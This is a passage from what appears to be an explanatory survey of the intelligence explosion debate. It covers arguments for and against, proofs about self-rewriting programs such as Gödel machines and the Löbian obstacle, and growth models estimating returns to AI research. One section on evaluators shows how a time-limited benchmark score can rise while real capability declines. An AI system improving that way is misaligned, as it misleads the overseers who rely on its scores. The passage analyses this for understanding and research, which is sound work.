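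So far, Hanson has been more accurate about how progress spreads, and Yudkowsky about how general the systems are. The argument remains unsettled because Yudkowsky's sudden jump would begin only when an AI could sustain its own improvement, and ordinary commercial progress could either precede such a jump or continue without one.

### Chollet on situated intelligence

François Chollet, who created the machine-learning library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He wrote that intelligence is always part of a larger system. A human mind needs a body, an environment and a culture, and children who grow up without human contact do not develop normal human intelligence. Improving the brain alone would therefore not produce unlimited intelligence. Chollet also cited the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random chance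 on average across all possible problems. He concluded that general intelligence doesn't exist, and that human intelligence, like an octopus's, is specialised for its own species' way of life.

Yudkowsky's best answer to the no free lunch theorem, in the reply that MIRI published, is that "all possible problems" includes worlds with no patterns at all, and we don't live in one. His example is predicting coin flips. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule estimates the chance of heads after M heads and N tails as (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so it can learn the bias of any coin. A person can also notice that a coin is alternating between heads and tails, which Laplace's rule would miss. Each predictor copes with more kinds of pattern than the last, so "more general" has a clear meaning here, even though none of the three would beat chance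 when averaged over all possible sequences.

Chollet's point about culture is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky replied with the example of two Go programs. AlphaGo learned from a large collection of human games, but its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used none and reached a far superhuman level after three days of playing against itself. So a machine can sometimes do without the culture people rely on. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so the program could always evaluate its results perfectly. In most scientific research, answers come from the environment, often slowly. Chollet's argument therefore doesn't rule out an explosion, but it gives a reason to expect the outside world to limit its speed.

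Chollet also argued that science advances at a roughly linear rate even though the effort put into it grows exponentially. If AI research is similar, each further step of the same size needs a multiple of the effort that went into the last. The best reply is Yudkowsky's point about reinvestment, that discoveries in AI could directly increase the amount of research AI can do, whereas scientific discoveries have not made scientists' brains any faster. An explosion would still require that increase to outpace the rising difficulty of research, and we can't tell from the history of human science whether it would.

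### Thorstad on growth

Thorstad grants that machines may approach human intelligence, but he disputes that their intelligence would then keep growing at an exponential or faster rate until it was orders of magnitude beyond ours. Rapid growth often levels off. A 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026, but the United Nations projection he cites shows it leveling off at around 11 billion.

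Thorstad regards the claim that there will be an intelligence explosion as extraordinary and asks for strong evidence to match. One of several reasons he gives to expect a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find in most fields. After adjusting for inflation, drug companies won approval for more than 40 drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and for fewer than one in the 2000s. Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* made the best-known case for an explosion, had cited the steady progress of computer chips to argue that AI might become easier to improve as it advanced. Thorstad points out that keeping that progress going between 1971 and 2014 took an eighteenfold increase in research effort.

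Bottlenecks and physical limits could also slow progress. If nine-tenths of a process becomes almost instantaneous and the rest stays the same, the whole process becomes at most ten times as fast. Finally, intelligence may grow much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on leading chips grew about 33-million-fold in 50 years, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance.

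The last comparison is less damaging than it appears, because it depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, in which every extra 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against the same opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds. Chalmers had noticed this measurement problem, which affects both sides. Neither ratings nor odds measure how much better a system has become at designing its successor.

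Rising difficulty is a better argument against an explosion, but it doesn't settle the matter either. As Thorstad notes, many models of an explosion already assume that ideas get harder to find. Chips kept improving even as research productivity fell, because companies kept doing more research. If AI did the research, each success could increase the supply of research effort, which did not happen with drugs or crops. The outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty.

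Thorstad's case is much stronger against endless growth than against a short burst. AI research that became ten times as fast and then hit a bottleneck would not be the explosion he describes, but it could still fit a decade of work into a year. He is right that Chalmers and Bostrom have not shown that rapid growth would last. His low starting probability of an explosion is less clearly justified, because in most of his examples of slowing growth, the product being improved did not help carry out the research.

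### What would explode, and what is the "self"?

The AI researcher Marcus Hutter expects a singularity but asks what would explode. Suppose that computers double in speed with every two years of work by their designers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and the total never exceeds four years. This "speed explosion" needs no increase in intelligence. If everything in a simulated world sped up equally, its inhabitants might not notice.

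Chalmers agrees with Hutter that speed and intelligence are hard to separate, and that outsiders probably could not observe the whole process. But he thinks an explosion would likely affect the outside world, and that the inhabitants could compare themselves with processes that had not sped up. Better algorithms would lead to new kinds of thinking as well as faster thinking. Which of these counts as intelligence may not matter in practice, since a machine that did five years of work in a second would transform research either way. The distinction matters more for forecasting, because faster computers depend on factories and energy, while a better algorithm may need neither.

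Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. Something has to supply the loop's evaluator and revise it when necessary. Current models have become much better at tasks where a program can check the answer, but it doesn't follow that they can evaluate the rest of AI research. Salvaggio compares a closed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker, and argues that copies of one model lack the variety needed to keep finding new ideas.

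In an experiment Salvaggio cites, agents attempted research questions from papers submitted to a 2026 AI conference but not yet published, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed to start again. The experiment doesn't show that later agents would fail in the same way.

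The best reply to the broader question is that an explosion doesn't require a single, closed self. Yudkowsky, in MIRI's reply, thought it made little practical difference whether the intelligence was one agent or a hundred, so long as they acted coherently. A whole company can be the improver, and its experiments and researchers bring in new information. This answers the microphone analogy, but if people supply the judgement in the loop, improvement can go only as fast as they do.

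### What argument can settle

These arguments are enough to reject the most confident claims on both sides. Good was wrong to write that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, because the gains may shrink with each new design. Chollet's claim that an explosion is impossible also fails, because neither the no-free-lunch theorem nor the importance of culture rules one out.

Whether self-improvement would lead to an explosion depends on quantities that nobody can work out by reasoning alone. Yudkowsky illustrates this with the first controlled nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. Enrico Fermi understood how neutrons behave in uranium well enough to calculate in advance that his pile of uranium and graphite would become able to sustain a reaction between the 56th and 57th layers. Nobody understands nearly as well how hard it is to improve intelligence, so researchers have to estimate from evidence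 how much each advance in AI adds to research and how much harder the next advance will be.

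## What has been proved about machines that rewrite themselves

Nobody has proved that AI would or would not cause an intelligence explosion, but researchers have proved narrower claims about programs that change themselves. The best-known proof is about a program that adopts a change only after proving that the change is useful. Other results are about the improvements such a program must miss, the limits of automatic tests, and models that learn only from their own output. Each proof depends on assumptions that many working AI systems don't meet.

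### The Gödel machine

In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that can rewrite any part of its own code. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 how a mathematical statement can refer to itself.

The machine starts with a program in two parts. One part deals with the outside world and can be any ordinary learning algorithm, and the other searches for proofs. A formula called the utility function, written u, sets the goal. In Schmidhuber's main version, u is the total reward the machine can expect from now until the end of its life.

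The initial program also contains axioms, which are statements it can use in a proof without proving them. They describe what each hardware instruction does and what resources it uses, which inputs count as reward, how the environment may behave, and the utility function. Other axioms describe the initial program itself, which is possible without circularity because a program can contain instructions for printing its own code.

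The proof searcher runs many small programs that try to write proofs. They can extend a proof only by adding an axiom or by applying a rule of logic to earlier lines, so no invalid step can enter. They can also propose a replacement for the machine's software, including the proof searcher. The machine installs a replacement only when it has a proof that

u(switch now) > u(keep searching)

Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal because the right-hand side includes any better replacement the machine might find if it kept searching, so the proof has to show that switching now beats waiting for one. The proof also has to account for the later rewrites that the new program would make, so it covers changes to the improver, changes to the way the improver changes, and so on.

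Here "optimal" is relative to the chosen utility function and the initial searcher, and the result assumes that the axioms are consistent. A far better program might exist that the searcher would take too long to find.

### A rewrite that would qualify

In an invented example, a Gödel machine earns one unit of reward for each file it sorts and has 100,000 steps of working time left, not counting time spent on proofs. Its present routine takes 10 steps per file. The searcher finds a routine that gives the same results in 5 steps, but installing it would take 1,000 steps, during which the machine would sort nothing.

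With the old routine, the machine would sort 10,000 more files. With the new one it would sort 99,000 ÷ 5 = 19,800. This doesn't prove that the machine should switch now, because it might do better by waiting for a third routine. But suppose the axioms also imply that reading a file takes 5 steps and that installing any routine takes 1,000. Then no routine can be faster than the new one, and a machine that waited d steps before switching would sort at most 19,800 − d/10 files, so switching now is provably best. The replacement can also leave out the proof searcher, since there are no useful rewrites left to find.

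Schmidhuber's example is a rewrite that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher. The machine would only have to prove that rewriting had the higher utility, without calculating exact utilities. Such a rewrite would be recursive, since a faster searcher finds further rewrites sooner. In Good's argument each machine designs a more intelligent one, but a Gödel machine only pursues its utility function and need not become more intelligent. Schmidhuber points out that if the greatest reward came from repeating one simple action as quickly as possible, the machine might delete most of its software.

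### Why it has not become a practical route

The sorting example works because the benefit follows from the code and the hardware, which is true of few useful changes to an AI system. An engineer who retrains a language model can't prove that the new weights will give better answers, because that depends on what people will ask. Schmidhuber replies that the axioms can describe an uncertain environment in terms of probabilities, and that researchers already prove theorems about learning in such environments. Such a proof is only as reliable as the probabilities it starts from. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) objects that these probabilities are arbitrary, which makes a proof about the environment no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a good objection, but it doesn't affect proofs about the code alone, such as a proof that two routines always give the same output.

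Proof search also takes an enormous amount of computing time. Schmidhuber's initial searcher gives each proof-writing program a share of the time that shrinks exponentially with the program's length. If there are ten possible instructions, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰. A computer that ran a billion steps per second would need more than 3,000 years to give it a single step. The machine can speed up its searcher only after it has proved that the change is worthwhile. Schmidhuber allows for other initial searchers, and a language model that is good at writing proofs would find them much faster, though it would not make more changes provable.

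Finally, some good rewrites can't be proved good. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and Schmidhuber accepts that his machine must ignore improvements it can't prove. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) describe a simple case in which an old program runs forever on some input, scoring zero, and a new one gives the right answer. To prove that the new program is better, the machine has to prove that the old one never stops. No sound proof system can do this for every program that never stops, so a machine that requires proof misses infinitely many real improvements.

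Schmidhuber argues that people could not do much about such cases either, but people can try a promising change without a proof, see how it performs and reverse it if it fails. Most self-improving systems now work this way, and a later section covers experiments with several.

### Trusting a successor

In the sorting example, the replacement stops looking for proofs, so the machine can predict everything the replacement will do. A successor that keeps rewriting itself is harder to approve, because the machine can't examine all of the successor's future proofs. It needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true.

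Löb's theorem makes it difficult for a machine to prove that a rewritten version of itself will reason correctly. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) explains that the theorem applies to any logical system at least as powerful as standard arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true", it can already prove X. A system that could prove this for every X could therefore prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove that all of its own theorems are true, and it can't prove this about a successor that uses the same logic. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 paper.

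One way around it is to give the successor a weaker logic and give the first machine an axiom that the weaker logic is sound. The successor then has the same problem and must give its own successor an even weaker logic. A machine with ten levels of such axioms could approve ten generations, but the last could not approve another like itself.

The obstacle can sometimes be avoided. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two constructions by Yudkowsky and Herreshoff of an endless sequence of agents. Each agent can justify activating the next, and their power to prove things never falls below a set level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent when agents use them to reason about themselves, and proposes two that avoid the problem.

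The Löbian obstacle applies to systems that require a proof before they act. An AI company that approves a new model based on tests and human judgement doesn't face it, but also has no proof that the model is trustworthy.

### Programs that read their own code

Stephen Kleene's second recursion theorem, from 1938, shows that a program can always be written to have access to its own code. Formally, for any computable function f that transforms one program into another, there is a program e that behaves the same as f(e).

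In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) use the theorem to construct a program that simulates its own code for a limited number of steps, evaluates the result and writes a modified version of itself. They call a program's ability to simulate itself "introspection". In their formal model, such a program can reach any other program through a finite series of changes, and under suitable definitions it is equivalent to a Gödel machine. The construction assumes that evaluation and modification always finish. It shows that complete self-modification is possible, but most of the programs it can reach would be useless.

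Zhang and colleagues also conjecture that a system can keep improving itself without outside help only if it starts with this ability. They compare the threshold to von Neumann's critical size for self-reproducing automata, and judge, without proof, that current language models fall below it. There is no evidence that a language model can recover an adequate description of its own weights. But an agent can often read the files that make up its scaffold, and a company has its models' weights and training code. If the improver is the whole company, it already has much of the access that a model alone lacks.

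Kleene's theorem also limits what an automatic evaluator can do. Moser and colleagues prove that no evaluator can always reach a decision while accepting every real improvement and rejecting everything else. Given an old program that scores zero, one can write a new program that runs the evaluator on its own code, then gives the wrong answer if accepted and the right answer if rejected. The evaluator is wrong either way, because it accepts the new program only when it is no better than the old one and rejects it only when it is better. Zhang and colleagues similarly prove that no general procedure can determine whether a change is an improvement.

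Adding randomness doesn't help, even if the evaluator is allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time. Hiding the evaluator's code makes the troublesome program harder to write, but the program still exists. The theorem rules out a perfect evaluator for all possible programs when there is no limit on how long they run. It doesn't show that self-improvement is impossible. It also doesn't cover an evaluator that consults a person, though the person may still be wrong.

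Most real loops avoid the theorem in another way, by testing a limited number of candidates under a time limit. If any candidate improves the time-limited score, an evaluator can then find one. The troublesome program no longer works, because it would run out of time running the evaluator inside itself.

But the time-limited score can rise while the system loses the ability to solve some tasks at all. Moser and colleagues prove this with a construction. In the ten-task case, the first program solves every task, but too slowly to count, so its score is zero. Each update makes one task fast enough to count and breaks another. After five updates, the score has risen to five, while the number of tasks the program can solve with unlimited time has fallen from ten to five. The final program is better for users who need answers within the time limit but much worse for those who can wait.

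This second result assumes only a benchmark with a time limit, so many real systems meet its assumptions. It shows that such a decline can happen, but not how often. Moser and colleagues recommend occasional evaluations with a longer limit, which would expose the loss.

### What rewriting cannot add

Lu (2026), in *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, proves that one fixed program can simulate the whole process of self-rewriting, including every change to the improver and the evaluator. If the process always reaches a correct yes-or-no answer, an ordinary program with the same outside resources could reach it too. Self-rewriting therefore doesn't let a program solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will eventually stop.

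Any self-editing software on an ordinary computer meets the main assumption, provided that the theorem counts every outside source the software consults as a resource. Even so, the theorem places almost no limit on practical progress, and an intelligence explosion could take place within that limit. The theorem doesn't account for speed or memory, so a program that takes a second counts the same as one that takes a billion years. Lu gives the example of an agent that stores more and more answers in a table. It can quickly answer a growing range of questions, although it never solves anything that a slower program couldn't.

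The ability to revise an improver also doesn't guarantee an advantage. In one of Lu's experiments, a program asked a teacher questions to learn a hidden rule. After different inputs became common, a version that could revise how it chose questions had settled the answers to about 50% of inputs, averaged over the stages before it finished, compared with 9% for a version that couldn't. But a simple method that always picked the most informative question from the current sample reached 53% with much less computation.

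### Learning without outside information

The result most often used against recursive self-improvement in language models concerns models that train on their own output. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, describes each round of training with the formula

P′ₜ = αₜP + (1 − αₜ)Qₜ

P is the true distribution of the data, Qₜ is what the current model produces, and αₜ is the share of the training signal that comes from outside the model. The next model learns to imitate the mixture P′ₜ.

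If α is zero, each model learns only from a sample of the previous model's output, and rare things disappear. A phrase that turns up once in 10,000 samples has about a 37% chance of being absent from a training set of 10,000. If the next model reproduces that set exactly, it will never produce the phrase, and no later model can recover it. Small errors also accumulate from round to round, because no outside data corrects them.

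The proof that variety declines assumes that each model can fit its sample closely enough to lose whatever the sample left out. Real language models usually give unseen text some probability, so their variety would decline less neatly than in the proof. A later section covers experiments in which models did deteriorate this way.

Zenil first claimed that collapse follows whenever the outside share shrinks towards zero. The current version says that the share can shrink towards zero without causing collapse, as long as its cumulative influence does not vanish. For example, if each model learns its mixture perfectly and the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, then 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1% of the original error remains after 99 rounds. If the shares are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, still with perfect learning, the remaining error never falls below half. With imperfect learning,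 the sampling errors would also have to shrink, for example through larger training sets.

Zenil argues that the strongest predictions of a singularity assume ever less outside input, and so meet the conditions for collapse. This confuses independence from people with isolation from the world, since an AI that runs its own experiments gets outside information without human help. Systems that repeatedly train on their own unfiltered output do meet the theorem's assumptions. Zenil accepts that the theorem doesn't cover self-play under fixed rules, proof checkers, or code whose performance a computer measures. It also doesn't cover a company that collects new data or has people select the outputs.

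In an experiment by Zenil, learners tried to infer the hidden rules behind sequences. After 14 rounds, a closed loop, which trained only on its own output, predicted the sequences' continuations with 54% accuracy and had found the exact rule in 2% of cases. A loop with an outside checker, which tested randomly chosen cases, reached 99% accuracy and found the rule in 88%. Both loops agreed perfectly with the evidence they had accepted, so internal consistency could not show which was improving. The closed loop mostly stagnated rather than collapsing.

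Even a closed loop can make better use of information it already has. The rules of Go determine which moves are best, but a program needs a great deal of computation to find them. More generally, Lu argues that further computation can draw out useful consequences of existing information but can't supply a missing fact. If two situations look identical to a system but require different answers, it can't get both right, however long it computes.

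Tom Schaul of Google DeepMind set out a more hopeful view in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (2024). Schaul argued that an agent in a closed system can master any desired ability if it meets three conditions:

1. Its feedback is informative enough and aligned with what the people judging it want.
2. Its experience covers a broad enough range of situations.
3. It has enough capacity and resources to learn.

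This is an argument in a position paper, not a theorem about language models. It is compatible with Zenil's result because Schaul and Zenil use "closed" differently. Schaul's closed system can contain a source of feedback from the start, such as the rules of a game, and Zenil would count that source as an outside signal.

A program that learns Go by playing against itself can meet all three conditions. The rules always determine the winner, the program can play a huge variety of games, and its network can be large enough to learn from them. A model that grades its own answers may fail the first condition. In Chenyu Zhou's experiment, described earlier, the judge passed more and more answers, but their accuracy did not improve.

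An example from Lu shows how the second condition can fail even when the feedback is perfect. A learner has to discover a rule that depends on the last three binary digits of a number. It asks about 3, 5 and 6 (011, 101 and 110 in binary), and the teacher correctly answers 0, 1 and 1. Two rules fit these answers. The answer could be 1 when exactly one of the last two digits is 1, or it could be the first of the three digits. The rules disagree about the number 1 (001), so asking about it would show which is right, but only because the learner already knows what kinds of rule are possible. Lu proves that no general procedure can work out a sufficient set of questions from the code of any two candidate programs. Nobody has a list of tests that would guarantee correct behaviour in every situation for a system as complex as a language model.

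## Growth models and the question of diminishing returns

Economists and forecasters have written equations to compare how much each advance in AI helps research with how much harder the next advance is to make. The equations give a condition for an intelligence explosion, and researchers have tried to estimate from data whether AI meets it.

### Solomonoff's "infinity point"

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, imagined that machines could do the work of human computer scientists and that someone spent a fixed sum on them every year. In the model, c is the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. With s for yearly spending, the equations are

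dc/dt = s × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.1733 × c

In the first equation, the community grows each year by as much as that year's money buys. The constant in the second makes x double every four years if the community stays at its original size, which was Solomonoff's figure for the pace at the time. A community twice as large would double x in two years, making the next machines cheaper and the community even larger.

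If s is 0.1, enough money to add the equivalent of a tenth of the human community in a year at starting prices, c becomes infinite after about 11 years. With ten times the money it takes 4.6 years, and with a tenth of the money it takes 21.5. Most of the growth comes at the end. For s = 0.1, the community takes just over five years to double, but later grows from 10 times its original size to 100 times in about one year.

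Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and predicted only that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years. A more serious problem is that research never gets harder in this model, so a community of fixed size could keep doubling x every four years forever. Thorstad pointed out that, in practice, chip companies needed more and more research to keep up their pace.

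### The growth equation

To allow for rising difficulty, Bostrom's *Superintelligence* defines the rate at which a system's intelligence increases as "optimisation power", the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by "recalcitrance", its resistance to improvement. Once a system does much of the work of improving itself, optimisation power rises with its intelligence. If recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls fast enough, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises fast enough, progress slows. The ratio is a clear way to state the disagreement, but neither quantity has a unit, so nobody can measure them.

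Economists use a more measurable version, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe how research raises productivity. For AI software, leaving out a constant, it is

dS/dt = S¹⁻ᵇ × Rᵃ

S is the quality of the software, measured by how much AI work the same computers can do with it. If S doubles, they can run twice as many equally capable AI researchers. This gives "twice as good" a definite meaning, which Chalmers's scale of intelligence lacked. R is the amount of research.

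The exponent a describes how much extra research speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If a is 0.6, doubling the research makes progress about 1.5 times as fast. Solomonoff guessed the opposite for machines, because he thought the parts of one large machine would communicate much better than people do. The exponent b describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 0.5, each time the software doubles in quality, the same amount of research produces a percentage growth rate about 29% lower.

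Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate, Rᵃ × S⁻ᵇ. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of computers stays fixed. Software that is twice as good then does twice as much research, so R is proportional to S, and the growth rate is proportional to

Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

Growth speeds up as the software improves if a is greater than b, and slows down if a is smaller. Economists call the ratio r = a/b the returns to research, and the threshold for an explosion is r = 1. The ratio has much the same role as k in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear chain reaction.

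Researchers can estimate r from ordinary human research too. If research input grows steadily for long enough, r is the number of times the software doubles for each doubling of the input.

### Two invented cases

In the table, a and b are invented, and the first doubling takes one year in both cases.

| | a = 0.6, b = 0.5 | a = 0.35, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Returns to research, r | 1.2 | 0.7 |
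| Length of each doubling, compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.11 |
| Time for 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 years | 16.7 years |
| Time for 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 11.2 years | 64 years |
| Time for infinitely many doublings | About 15 years | Infinite |

In the first case, the doublings shorten steadily enough that an endless series of them would take only about 15 times as long as the first. This infinite growth in a finite time is a feature of the model that real software couldn't reproduce. On a fixed set of computers, software can't do an unlimited amount of work, because every useful task takes some minimum number of operations. As software approached that limit, further gains would become much harder to find, r would fall below 1 and growth would level off.

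So we can't infer from r > 1 how far an explosion would go. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, tried to estimate this with a model in which progress slows as software nears its limits. Their estimates, which they call guesses, are about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten years into that time.

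Progress could also be very fast for a while with r below 1, because automation might increase the amount of research all at once. Suppose that in the second case, AI systems replace human researchers and do ten times as much research from the first day. The growth rate rises to about 2.2 times its old level. It then declines, but stays above the old level until the software is more than 200 times as good as at the start. Such a burst would eventually slow down, but people at the time might find it hard to distinguish from an explosion.

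### Estimates of r

The most careful estimates of r for software come from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). Their best data are for Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They measured output using 255 measurements of its playing strength, converted into the computing time each improvement saved, and input by the number of tests developers ran on proposed changes each day. They estimated r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. That is slightly below the threshold, but the data don't rule out a value above it.

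For four other fields, they had only an average rate of progress, and they counted the researchers who had published on the subject. They combined each rate with a broad initial range of possible values for r.

| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |
| Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic problems) | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |

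All four central estimates are above 1, but only the range for SAT solvers excludes values below 1, and the evidence behind it is thin. Erdil and colleagues took the rate of progress from another paper's statement that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware, and assumed that hardware doubled every two years.

The figures also depend on what counts as research. The number of people working on leading chess programs can grow much faster than the number working on all game-playing programs, and faster growth in the input gives a lower estimate of r. People may also put more work into a field because it is going well, which makes it hard to tell how much of the progress their work caused.

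The threshold of 1 applies to software that gets more AI work out of the same computers, but some of the data measure other kinds of progress. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* points out that the computer vision figure measures how much computing power it takes to train a model, and the reinforcement learning figure measures how much experience a program needs in order to learn. Epoch AI, which published the paper and is the research organisation where Erdil and colleagues worked, gives more weight to the chess result and doesn't regard the estimates as strong evidence for an explosion driven by software alone.

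Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more willing to draw that conclusion. In a March 2025 report for the research group Forethought, they argued that fully automated AI research could set off a software intelligence explosion. But the historical data they had to work from has an important weakness, because researchers' computers improved along with their software. Some of the progress that a simple model attributes to people may have come from better hardware, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware than in the historical data. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, blame the experts' disagreement mainly on flawed data and models of this kind.

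For comparison, Erdil and colleagues put r for the whole United States economy at about 0.25. If AI research had the same returns as average research, it would fall far short of the threshold. Software seems to have much higher returns, so the question is still open for AI. The figure for the economy is also doubtful, because research and productivity rose together so closely between 1948 and 2014 that the data give only weak evidence that one affected the other.

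### How fast AI algorithms improve

To estimate r for language models, researchers need to know how quickly the models' algorithms improve. They usually measure this by how much less computing power it takes each year to train a model to a given level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists estimates from a threefold improvement a year for pretraining, the first stage of training, to tenfold for the whole process. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) puts many AI tests on a common scale and estimates a sixfold improvement a year.

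The estimates differ so much partly because nobody observes algorithmic progress directly. Researchers estimate how much of the rise in ability is due to extra computing power and attribute the rest to algorithms. Any error in the estimate for computing power therefore causes an error in the estimate for algorithms, and AI companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

In December, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of Anthropic, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in models' abilities in recent years. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time. Outsiders have typically overestimated how many operations it used. If they overestimated more for recent models than for older ones, they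 attributed too much of the progress to computing power, and algorithms have improved faster than they thought.

That would raise r only if research input had not also grown faster than people thought. Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible, because a company can train its final model with little computing power after using a lot of it to discover how. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs. If better algorithms come from experiments on that scale, a large number of AI researchers might soon run short of computers.

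### Compute as a second input

The growth equation treats research as a single quantity, but AI research takes both thinking and computing power, or "compute". In an explosion driven by software alone, the amount of thinking grows enormously while the number of computers stays the same. The result depends on how well the extra thinking can make up for the lack of extra compute.

Suppose a laboratory with enough computers for 100 experiments a month suddenly gets ten times as many researchers. Thinking and compute are substitutes if the larger staff can design smaller, better experiments and learn far more from the same computers. They are complements if the original researchers had already chosen the 100 best experiments, leaving the newcomers little to do but wait for results.

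Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements. Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* that if σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still r > 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of compute limits useful research however many AI researchers there are, and growth can accelerate only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, since human researchers could then have produced an explosion without any help from AI.

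To estimate σ, they collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how far each company shifted from staff to compute as compute became cheaper relative to wages. A large shift suggests that compute can replace people.

Their first model gave a σ of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In their second, they assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest current models, so they counted how many such experiments a company could afford. This gave a σ of −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

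The two results are opposite because a given calculation became much cheaper, while leading models grew so fast that testing an idea at full size became more expensive, even compared with wages. Over the same period, companies spent a growing share of their money on compute. If the relevant price is that of a calculation, they were replacing people with compute, but if it is that of a full-size experiment, they kept buying as the price rose, presumably because they couldn't do without the experiments. Better algorithms don't remove the bottleneck created by large experiments, because they make the experiments and the leading models more powerful by the same factor.

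The data are too weak to choose between the models. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. If the true ratio was different but constant, the error would matter little, but if the ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong. Their staff numbers also include people who do no research. As the study points out, which model is right depends on whether small experiments reliably predict what works in large models.

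Some evidence suggests that improvements in algorithms often depend on having more compute. Cunningham and colleagues discuss work by Hans Gundlach and others, who found that algorithms for pretraining improved about 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold at small scale. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms would stop helping until companies had more compute to run them on. But another possible explanation is that researchers knew they would soon have more compute, so they had little reason to look for algorithms that worked well without it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for such algorithms and find them.

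### Is the loop strong enough yet?

In practice, AI does only part of AI research, so R doesn't rise in step with S. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two ways better AI can help, by getting more research out of each chip and by taking over tasks that only people could do before. The second matters because research tasks depend on one another, so the tasks left to people can delay all the rest. The model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments, which could still prevent an explosion.

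Cunningham and colleagues propose a condition that applies before AI does all the research. They multiply three quantities, and AI progress can keep accelerating without extra people or computers if the product is above 1:

1. the returns to research, r
2. the increase in research effort from a given gain in AI's capabilities
3. the gain in capabilities from a given improvement in algorithms

They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests. Each doubling of algorithmic efficiency has added about 4.5 points to the index. They set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both grown about threefold a year. Progress can then sustain itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive. At that rate, 4.5 points would roughly double the research effort, just enough for the next doubling of efficiency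 to take no longer than the last.

For the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. The score of Anthropic's models rose by 16 points between February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity, and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, well short of 15%. The true figure may be lower, because people tend to overestimate such gains and faster engineering speeds up only part of research.

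This is reasonable evidence that the loop was not self-sustaining on average over that period. But Cunningham and colleagues think the effect of each point has been rising, which would put recent points closer to the threshold than the 9% average. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19%, which is above the threshold.

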